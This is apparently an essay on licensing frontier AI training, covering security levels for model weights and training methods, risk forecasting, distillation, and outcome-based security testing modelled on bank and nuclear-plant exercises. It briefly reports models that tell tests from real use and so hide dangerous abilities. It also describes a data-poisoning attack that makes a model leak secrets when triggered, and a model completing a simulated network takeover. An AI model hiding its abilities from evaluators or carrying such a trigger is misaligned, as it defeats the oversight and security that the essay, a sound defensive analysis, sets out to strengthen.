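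A single required level, if it is high, still protects a model that turns out more capable than expected. It is also easy to administer, because the reviewer need not argue about what each model will be able to do. But if the level is SL4, every applicant has to pay for it, including those whose models turn out ordinary, and applicants will press the reviewer to set a level they can all afford. A single level of SL3 would be cheaper but too weak for the highly capable models that people worry about.

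Basing the required security level on measured capability keeps the cost in proportion to the danger, and most developers' policies work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the principle as a rule that if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of protection must reach another. In the example, this rule requires the right level of protection, but too late. If an upgrade takes *u* months and the developer has *w* months' warning before the model crosses the threshold, the weights spend max(0, *u* − *w*) months with too little protection. Without any warning, that is the full 18 months. Pausing training wouldn't shorten this period, because the saved copies already exist. The developer could quickly encrypt the copies and take them offline, but then nobody could use the model.

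A developer can have little warning that a model is becoming dangerous. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later the company concluded that it had. A data centre takes longer than that to build. There may also be no warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

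A forecast gives the reviewer a required security level before there are any weights to steal. But the applicant makes the forecast and saves money if it is low. Even an honest applicant may not be able to forecast well. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin between the model tested and a larger one that might be dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques.

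Rough forecasts can still be useful when progress is gradual. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its safeguards before the models reached it. A template from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, similarly has developers adopt security measures before their models develop hazardous abilities.

The reviewer would do best to combine the rules and require the highest of three levels: a minimum for every licensed run, the forecast plus one level, and the level indicated by the latest tests. In the example, the developer would have started at SL4 and the surprise would have done no harm. A run with a forecast of SL2 would start at SL3, which is cheaper than requiring SL4 for every run. Stelling and colleagues also favour safety margins, because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. But nobody has the data to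 show that one level is enough, so the licence should state in advance that if a model needs more security than the margin provides, training stops and the copies stay encrypted and offline until the upgrade is complete.

### What developers and the EU promise now

Current commitments are weaker than this, and some have weakened over time. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, explains that the company now presents some of those protections as recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise its policy. The old promise was therefore less firm than many people thought.

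Anthropic now presents its own plans alongside its recommendations. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the first group, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises experimental security projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but no particular security level.

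Anthropic's reason is that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. That supports requiring a licence as much as it excuses not having one, because a licence would bind the rivals too. Anthropic largely accepts this. It thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

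The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Critical rule is the more useful precedent for a training licence, because it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, notes that it did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a model that reached Critical. By August 2026, OpenAI had a model at or near that threshold and was rewriting the framework. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described training frontier models without live internet access and reviewing safety before each new stage. Those measures are mainly meant to stop the model from escaping, though cutting a network off from the internet also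 makes it harder to steal from.

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds most directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend about SL4 for a model that automates AI research, while Thiergart and colleagues list a laboratory approaching that point as a primary use case for SL5. This unresolved disagreement matters because it concerns the model whose security level a reviewer would most want to get right. Developers have an interest in the cheaper level, and people who volunteer to write an SL5 standard are likely to think that somebody needs it.

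The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, leaves more to the developer. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any others the developer expects given its models' current and expected capabilities, so each developer decides for itself whether to plan for attacks by a state. A draft asked for at least SL3, but the final text doesn't specify a RAND level. It lists measures such as encryption, background checks and a register of the places where weights are stored. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

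None of these documents could serve as a security plan. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell what a company would do or whether it had kept its commitments. The scores predate the 2026 rewrites. They also measure only what the companies wrote, not what they did, but under a licence the reviewer would have to enforce the wording.

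### Why the plan needs dates

Developers can buy some security measures quickly, but not the ones that distinguish SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, can shield a model's data from other software, but according to Thiergart and colleagues this shielding depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs don't claim to withstand a physical attack. A developer can't add the missing features after delivery, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to include them while the next chip is still being designed, years before anyone can buy it.

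Vetting staff also takes time. The top vetting tiers in the SL5 draft call for interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart considers American government clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign citizens who would be hard to replace.

Models may need SL5 security before it is available. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 the company also doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one to two years. If these dates are roughly right, the first model that arguably needs SL5 could exist a year or more before the first SL5 site.

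The developer could then honestly promise SL5 only for a later phase. The reviewer might allow the first part of training at SL4 and withhold permission for the rest, or for using the model in research, until the SL5 site was ready. This works only if the first phase cannot produce the dangerous model, because moving to the SL5 site would not protect weights already stolen from the SL4 site. The boundary between phases should therefore depend on what the model can do, with a safety margin, as well as on construction progress.

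Schedules slip even at companies that take them seriously. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a project to try working under extreme security. In April 2026 the first phase was due on 15 May, but in May the company moved the deadline to 30 September because it thought the same people would do more good on its general security improvements. In October it declared the goal broadly achieved. It had not focused on the physical security that the project was meant to include, but it had gone further than planned in other respects and had begun using some of the controls.

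These may well have been good decisions, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. Under a licence, however, the company couldn't decide for itself that "broadly" was good enough. The schedule would need intermediate steps that the reviewer can check, such as a signed chip contract, a finished building or a certain number of vetted staff. It should also state what the applicant may not do if it misses one. Otherwise the reviewer may learn that the building is late only once the model is finished, and be under great pressure to let the applicant carry on.

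### Stronger attackers and shorter-lived secrets

The level also has to remain adequate for as long as the licence lasts, and AI is giving weaker attackers better tools. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. No model had completed it before. The simulation had no defenders watching the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into an SL3 system.

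In September OpenAI designated Astra Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. SL3 allows for an attacker that has an occasional flaw of this kind. A criminal syndicate with unrestricted use of a model like Astra could have many, which would put it in OC4 in this respect.

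An attacker that uses AI models to find software flaws would not become much better at bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment of chips. Defenders can also use the same models to find their own flaws first. So the reviewer should strengthen the defences that rely on attackers knowing few secret software flaws, and give more weight to those that don't, rather than raise every requirement by a level. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, works however many software flaws the attacker knows.

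The shrinking lead of closed models weakens the case for a strict security requirement. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. On average, then, someone who stole a closed model at its release would have about four months before something similar was free to download, or less if the theft came later. The EU's code already reflects this reasoning by exempting a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available.

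A short lead could also allow some defences to be less strict. Under RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data, a thief would need two years to copy a usable version of a two-terabyte model. If the lead lasts only four months, the limit could be six times as high, because the thief would still not finish copying until the lead ended.

These trends affect different parts of the expected loss, *p*(*L* + *D*). Better hacking tools raise *p*, the chance of a theft, while a shorter lead reduces the harm from one. If the chance tripled and the harm halved, the expected loss would rise by half. For an ordinary model, the expected loss could easily rise or fall.

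A thief may need only a few months with the most dangerous models. Someone who steals a model that finds unknown software flaws can exploit those flaws before the owners of the affected systems fix them. A stolen model that speeds up AI research could help the thief develop better models sooner. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. At that pace, four months with the stolen model would yield as much progress as eight months without it, if the thief had enough chips to make use of it.

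The four-month gap is also an average for general ability. Open developers may be further behind in the particular skill that makes a model dangerous, or may decline to publish a model that has it. Open developers also keep up partly by training on closed models' answers, so the gap could widen if closed developers found a way to prevent that. Thiergart adds that security would matter even between equal rivals, because each would have a reason to sabotage the other's models.

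A reviewer could account for the lag without relying on it. It could set the required level as if no open equivalent will appear, then lower that level once someone publishes a model that does as well on the tests for dangerous abilities. Applicants with ordinary models would then face a lower requirement within months, while others would have to keep guarding theirs as long as no one else had released an equivalent.

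## Algorithmic secrets, which are harder to guard than weights

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they form one very large file that only a few machines need to hold. A new training method may fit in a paragraph, and every engineer who applies it has to know it. A security plan that protects the weights can therefore leave the methods exposed, and a reviewer would need a different way to judge each.

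### Why tests for weights fail for methods

The suggested SL4 limit on outgoing data is 100 gigabytes a year for a two-terabyte model. A ten-page description of a training method takes up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so more than three million copies could leave within that limit. A thief may not need the network at all, since an employee can explain the idea over dinner and a visitor can read it off a whiteboard.

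Limiting access is also harder. At SL3, no more than 20 people may make full copies of the weights, but hundreds of people may know a method in daily use. If each person who knows the method independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people who know it. That is 18 percent for 20 people and 95 percent for 300.

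Leaks of algorithmic secrets also don't leave much evidence. Someone can reveal a method in conversation, which won't show up in a log as a copied file might, and a rival that starts using the same method may have discovered it independently.

Methods are worth stealing because they save computing power. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a method, but can then apply it to every later model. Even the most valuable methods can be easy to steal. RAND's example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

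### Forty-four ways to steal a method

RAND based its study on a literature review, interviews and a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco. Of the 20 workshop participants, half attended in person and half sent in their answers. Nearly all were security specialists of some kind. Only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under the proposed rules had little say in them.

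The study lists 44 attacks in the same nine categories as the 2024 list for weights.

| Category of attack | Weights (2024) | Algorithmic secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
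| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| **All categories** | **38** | **44** |

RAND counts 38 attacks as carried over and six as new, though it must have regrouped some of the old ones, since four categories shrank. Five of the new attacks depend on what people can see, hear or remember: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, and learning them from former employees. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later leaks secrets when triggered.

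The experts thought that even an OC1 amateur could feasibly carry out some of these attacks, by exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers saw sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, about half the time within 15 minutes. The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy screens, and the experiment took place in ordinary offices, so the figure may not hold for an AI laboratory.

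A reviewer can't check the feasibility scores behind these findings because the appendix RAND cites for the full results covers a different subject.

### Dividing up what people know

RAND calls algorithmic secrets "insights" and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the weight security level with the same number. An applicant with weights at SL2 therefore couldn't claim ISL4 for its methods, though it could keep its weights at SL4 and its methods at ISL2.

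Unlike the SLs, the insight levels don't depend on the setting, because the same method can exist in code, on a slide and in somebody's head at once. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the secrets their work requires.

| Level | How the developer divides its secrets | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It doesn't | Confidentiality agreements, software that detects intrusions |
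| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, a formal procedure when staff leave |
| ISL3 | Compartments have codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements, and software enforces the boundaries | Background checks, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone | Travel approval, reporting of personal relationships, searches on leaving secure areas |
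| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site |

RAND illustrates this with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team, whose leader sends a summary without the recipe. By ISL4, the summary needs two approvals and carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a storage device that two people hand over together.

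Compartments limit how much a leaker can give away. If the 300 employees in the earlier example work in ten compartments of 30, the chance that somebody leaks something in a given year is still 95 percent. But the chance that any particular secret leaks falls to 26 percent, and a single leaker can reveal only a tenth of the company's secrets.

RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to disrupt work very little, ISL3 to cause noticeable friction, and the top two levels to change how the whole organisation works. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, which ISL5 would prevent the most sensitive teams from doing. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures protect secrets but impose a heavy burden, and they disagreed about whether the protection justified it.

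The study doesn't estimate how much research would be lost, but a simple example shows how large the loss could be. If a developer's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, they improve ninefold in two years. If compartments slowed this to a doubling each year, they would improve only fourfold. The developer would keep its secrets but fall behind a rival that didn't use compartments.

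### When a researcher changes jobs

A senior researcher might leave for a rival after five years and take no files. In her first month, she suggests an experiment that worked at her old company and talks her new colleagues out of three that failed there. She has saved them months of work, but it isn't obvious that she has stolen anything.

American and European law both protect information as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills they gained honestly in their normal work. A researcher who copies a code repository on her last day is therefore committing theft, but her sense of which experiments fail is mostly skill. A specific recipe she remembers falls in between. She may break the law by using it, but her old employer would have to prove that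 she did.

That is difficult, as Elon Musk's company xAI found when it sued OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of poaching at least eight employees to learn its secrets, and said two former employees had admitted to stealing some. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, according to Dagens' *Court throws out Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI*, because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced a theft or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* notes that she didn't allow another attempt. The rulings concern what xAI could allege against OpenAI, so a reviewer can't learn from them whether any secrets left xAI.

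Whether an employer can delay such a move depends on where the researcher works. California, where most leading American developers are based, voids almost all agreements not to join a competitor. Germany allows them for up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the employee's former earnings. China also allows them for up to two years, with compensation, for senior staff and others who know secrets.

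National law also limits vetting and monitoring. If a German company has a works council, a body elected by staff, it generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees. American employers generally can't favour citizens over other authorised workers unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. The terms of an international licence would probably not qualify for this exception until American law adopted them.

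Since the reviewer can't override these laws, the licence would have to state the aim and let each developer pursue it by lawful means. It could require developers to record who has learned which secrets, to end employees' access as soon as they give notice, and to offer them paid leave before their next job where the law allows. Six months of leave would be enough for a method that will be obsolete by then, but RAND notes that some methods stay valuable for years. The licence could also require developers to instruct recruits not to use a former employer's secrets, and to record that they have done so.

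When a researcher leaves a licensed developer, the reviewer should care most about where she goes. If she joins another licensed developer, her old employer may lose money, but whatever she helps to build will still need a licence. If she joins a developer outside the licensing system, her new work won't need a licence and rules for the hiring company won't apply, which leaves only the restrictions on her old employer.

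### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a model without entering the developer's building or hiring its staff. In distillation, a company sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

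Extraction is more ambitious, because the attacker tries to work out a model's weights or design from its answers. RAND reports that researchers with ordinary access to OpenAI models recovered one component, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. Experts disagree widely about how much further such attacks could go.

The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned on 8 September 2026 that distillation already happens on a large scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid their location behind resellers and spread their requests over many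 shared accounts.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions, because DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The details of the accusation also call for caution because it comes from one side of a national rivalry, although the general practice is not in doubt.

A billion tokens is about four gigabytes of text, or 0.2 percent of the size of a two-terabyte model. The company sells this text as its product, so even a perfectly secure weight enclave would not stop it from leaving the data centre. A model distilled from this text can be useful without fully matching the original, and it may cost much less to train. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* reports that the agencies warn distillation reduces the need for computing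 power, electricity and basic research. A developer could therefore obtain a highly capable model without a training run large enough to require a licence.

Developers can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of it, such as accounts that are active around the clock or that reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened. The agencies behind the warning suggest quietly giving suspected offenders less useful answers or switching them to a weaker model. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse service without knowing why. Technical flaws can also undermine these defenses. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes an OpenAI flaw that could have made distillation cheaper.

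A developer that uses its model only internally avoids the problem of distillation. A reviewer could therefore leave it out of the security plan for training and address it in the conditions for release, where checks on customers' identities and usage belong.

### Should a licence cover methods at all?

One can argue that the licence should cover only weights, because nobody can verify that a method is still secret. A reviewer can look for stray copies of a file but not of a method. To recognise a leaked method, the reviewer would also have to know it, and the reviewer's organisation could then leak it too. A condition that the reviewer can't test might reward applicants for confident promises.

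Secrecy also has a downside for the public, because other researchers can't check and improve unpublished methods, some of which make models safer. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes models more useful and better aligned with what people want. RAND takes no position on which methods developers should keep secret, and calls the wider question highly contested.

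A weights-only licence doesn't protect training methods, and a stolen method can help a developer avoid the licensing system altogether. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's scheme, and a secret method cuts this to a third. A thief could then train an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below the threshold. ControlAI's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would still cover this run, but not one that needed a tenth as much compute. Lowering the threshold would help only if the reviewer knew how much compute the method saved. The licence could require applicants to report these savings without requiring them to reveal their methods.

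With a stolen method, even a developer that ignores licensing altogether gets more from the same chips.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the reviewer can check precautions even if it can't check secrecy. It can compare a compartment's access list with the accounts that open its files, or check whether former employees still have working logins, without learning the method being protected. A reasonable licence would set a demanding level for the weights, ISL3 for the few methods that would save a thief the most computing power, and ISL2 for other methods. RAND thinks companies can probably reach ISL3 while remaining ordinary companies. The reviewer would then certify only that the applicant takes care, not that its methods are safe from theft by a state.

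### What outside safety evaluators could still see

Strict compartments could also make a model harder to check for dangerous behaviour. To interpret their tests, outside safety evaluators need to know how the developer trained the model. A good score means little, for example, if the training data contained similar tests. At ISL3 and above, the evaluators, like Dr Chen, might receive only a summary, and it might be written by the team whose work they were checking. At ISL5, perhaps nobody inside the company would know enough to spot what the summary left out.

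Employees would also find it harder to report a dangerous model. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2 and above, but describes it as a way to report security problems and doesn't mention dangerous models. ISL4 adds monitoring of what staff write and whom they contact. Employees would have to warn a regulator under that surveillance, so the licence should guarantee them a way to contact the reviewer that the developer can't monitor.

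The conflict is sharpest at ISL5, which restricts the protected methods to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. An American applicant that followed this rule could show its methods to hardly anyone at an international licensing body, because most of the body's staff would be foreign. The body could negotiate an exception for a few evaluators with access to every compartment, but foreign intelligence services would then have good reason to recruit those evaluators.

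## Judging security by results instead of design

If an applicant refuses to show foreign experts how it protects its weights and methods, the reviewer could still ask how well that protection held up under attack. Results from tests or real attacks are outcome evidence, as distinct from design evidence, which consists of the documents and inspections that show how a system works.

Judging security by results can reveal weaknesses that a checklist misses, such as a forgotten backup copy that a hired attacker finds. It also lets the reviewer learn that an attack failed without learning what stopped it. But the results only cover attacks that people have already tried.

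### What the reviewer could ask for

The most direct test is to hire attackers to try to steal a dummy file. The file should be as large as the real weights because, as RAND points out, the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A small file could get past defences that would stop two terabytes. A dummy made of random numbers can't be compressed the way real weights can, so testers should count as having succeeded if they get a tenth of it out, which is the effective size RAND assumes for real weights.

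The dummy also has to be where the real weights would be. A file on a backup drive doesn't test whether the copy in the chips' memory is protected, so the applicant could load an untrained model with the same dimensions and leave it running. If the testers fail to steal it, the regulator would learn almost nothing about the design from that result, but a great deal from the testers' log of what they tried.

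A decoy is a file, login or server that nobody has an honest reason to touch, fitted with an alarm. The fake weights on Anthropic's list of planned controls are an example. A triggered alarm is good evidence of an intruder or a prying employee, but the absence of alarms is weaker evidence that nobody got in, because a careful intruder may have recognised the decoys. Reporting the number of alarms reveals nothing about the network, but knowing where the decoys are would help a thief, so the reviewer shouldn't ask for their locations.

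Decoys can also expose a theft after it has happened. A developer could invent a project name, use it only in its protected files, and watch for it elsewhere. People who test the security of British banks do something similar with the names of real projects and secret assets.

Time to detection is how long the defenders take to notice an intruder. A reviewer can judge it only by comparing it with the time a theft would take. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy 200 gigabytes, a tenth of a two-terabyte model, in about 27 minutes. Under a bandwidth cap such as RAND's suggested SL4 limit on outgoing data, the same theft would take two years. Defenders who need a day to notice and cut the connection would save the weights only with the cap in place. A thief could learn little from an average detection time, but a breakdown by type of attack would show which methods go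 unnoticed longest.

Many companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. An unclaimed bounty shows only that nobody has both found a flaw and chosen to sell it to the company at that price. Brokers have offered millions of dollars for ways into current phones, so an unclaimed reward of $50,000 is weak evidence of good security. The developer is unlikely to let outsiders into its weight enclave, so a bounty probably won't test the most important defences. The terms of a bounty reveal which systems outsiders may attack, but those systems are usually visible from the internet anyway.

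Incident history covers past breaches, attempted thefts and near misses. Unlike a test, it involves real attackers, some of whom may have tools that no tester has. An account of each incident would show which defence failed, though the applicant may have replaced it since. However, the history includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

### How financial regulators test banks

Regulators already order realistic attacks on companies they supervise. British regulators have done this since 2014 through a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that they can request a test during routine supervision or after an incident, and a bank can also ask for one. The bank hires accredited outside specialists to study who might attack it and how, and then to carry out such an attack. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test,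 and the group must tell the regulator immediately if anyone else finds out.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about ten weeks for the research and 14 for the attack, which targets the bank's live systems. The whole project usually takes nine to 12 months. Testers have less time than real attackers and must obey the law, so if they get stuck, the bank may give them a "leg up" to the next stage. Afterwards they estimate how much further they could have got with more time and resources. The bank then agrees a repair plan with the regulator, which follows its progress but doesn't give a pass or fail grade.

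The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests and reports 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. A tactic is a single step in an attack, such as using a password left on a shared drive, so this figure isn't a failure rate. Some banks were poor at detecting intruders and at noticing data leaving the network, the second of which is the skill a developer would need most when guarding weights.

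The European Union requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) runs them under a framework called TIBER-EU. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide to the rules. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the testers plan how to get in, move through the bank's systems and get out again. For weights, getting out deserves the most attention, because a thief who has reached a very large file still has to remove it.

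At the end of the test, the supervising authority signs a certificate. The model wording in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) confirms only that the test met the requirements. If an AI applicant presented a similar certificate, the reviewer would know that a proper test had taken place, but not whether the applicant had kept the attackers out.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants undergo force-on-force exercises, which have a clearer winner. Mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) write the scenarios with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The attackers' abilities match the design basis threat, so both sides know what the defence is supposed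 to withstand.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives results for 33 exercises in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. "Ineffective" means that the guards didn't show they could carry out the approved defence plan effectively. In a marginal exercise, the guards protect enough equipment to prevent a disaster, but only after the attackers have "destroyed" some of the equipment. There were eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, never more than two in a year, and all of them led only to findings of very low security significance, the mildest grade.

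These results come from exercises that the plant knows about in advance, because it has to provide a second guard force to take part while the normal one keeps watch. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compares one failure in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 with a reported 95 percent failure rate at American airport checkpoints. The airport testers worked undercover, carrying mock explosives or banned weapons. Surprise probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because screening crowds of passengers is a different job from guarding a fence.

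A good result in an exercise is also evidence only about the kind of attack tested. In 2025, cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear power plants, while force-on-force inspections produced five. Similarly, an AI developer could stop an armed team and still have its weights stolen over the network.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | Force-on-force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Accredited specialists hired by the bank | Outside testers | A mock adversary force following the NRC's scenarios |
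| Frequency | At the regulators' request, including after an incident | At least every three years | Every three years, normally with two exercises |
| Full report | The bank. The regulator gets a version without technical details | The bank. The authority gets at least a summary | The NRC, which gives Congress details it withholds from the public |
| Published failure rate | No overall rate | No overall rate | Two of 33 exercises ineffective in 2025 |

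### How much thirty failed attempts prove

Suppose hired attackers try 30 times to steal the dummy file and fail every time. The chance of a successful theft could still be substantial. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. Statisticians call 9.5 percent the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, because with any higher *p*, the chance of 30 straight failures would be less than 5 percent.

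If the true rate were 9.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts would be 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 30 failures aren't enough to show that.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
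| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Even 30 attempts would be ambitious if each were a full test. CBEST's 2025 results cover only 13 tests for the whole British financial sector. Thirty attacks of 14 weeks each, run one after another, would take eight years. By then the applicant would have rebuilt its network several times, so the early results would describe systems that no longer exist.

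The applicant could reach 30 sooner by counting smaller attempts, but those are rarely independent. If one team sends 30 deceptive emails and the same filter stops them all, the emails are closer to one independent attempt than 30.

A successful theft in testing is far more informative than a failed one because it proves that there was a way in. With one success in 30 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 15 percent. If the applicant has since fixed the flaw, the result counts for less, but the applicant may have missed other flaws for the same reason. Like RAND's benchmarks, test results therefore give the reviewer better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

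### Hired testers and state services

A larger limitation is that the upper bound holds only for attackers like the testers, however many tests the applicant pays for. Ten testers working for 14 weeks put in less than three person-years of work, which is roughly an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation puts in about 100 person-years, and an OC5 operation puts in thousands. A clean test by a strong team can support a claim to SL3, but even 300 clean tests wouldn't establish SL4 or SL5.

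However hard it works, a hired team lacks the knowledge of secret software flaws and the access that an OC5 service has built up over decades. Testers also can't blackmail an engineer, place an agent in the company for five years or tamper with chips at the factory.

Giving the testers a leg-up can make up for some of this. The applicant could give them an administrator's login, or switch off one layer of defence as though an unknown flaw had defeated it. If the testers still fail, the remaining layers can withstand people of their skill. The reviewer would still not know how likely a state is to break the bypassed layer, or whether the same flaw would defeat the others too.

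A government's own hackers could play the attacker, much as soldiers help to plan the nuclear exercises. They would be more realistic opponents, but they would probably hold back the best secret flaws they know of, because using a flaw risks exposing it. The applicant would also be letting one member state's intelligence service into a network that is supposed to keep all such services out.

No agreed standard exists yet for testing at this level. *AI Security Priorities* ranks writing one, with tests calibrated to particular attackers, as the second most cost-effective of the field's tasks. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. The lack of a standard is still a problem, because two applicants could both report that elite testers had failed even though one had faced a much harder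 test.

### Preparing for the test

An applicant that knows when a test is coming can delay risky maintenance, put its best staff on duty and tell everyone to be suspicious of strangers. The test would then overstate how secure the applicant normally is.

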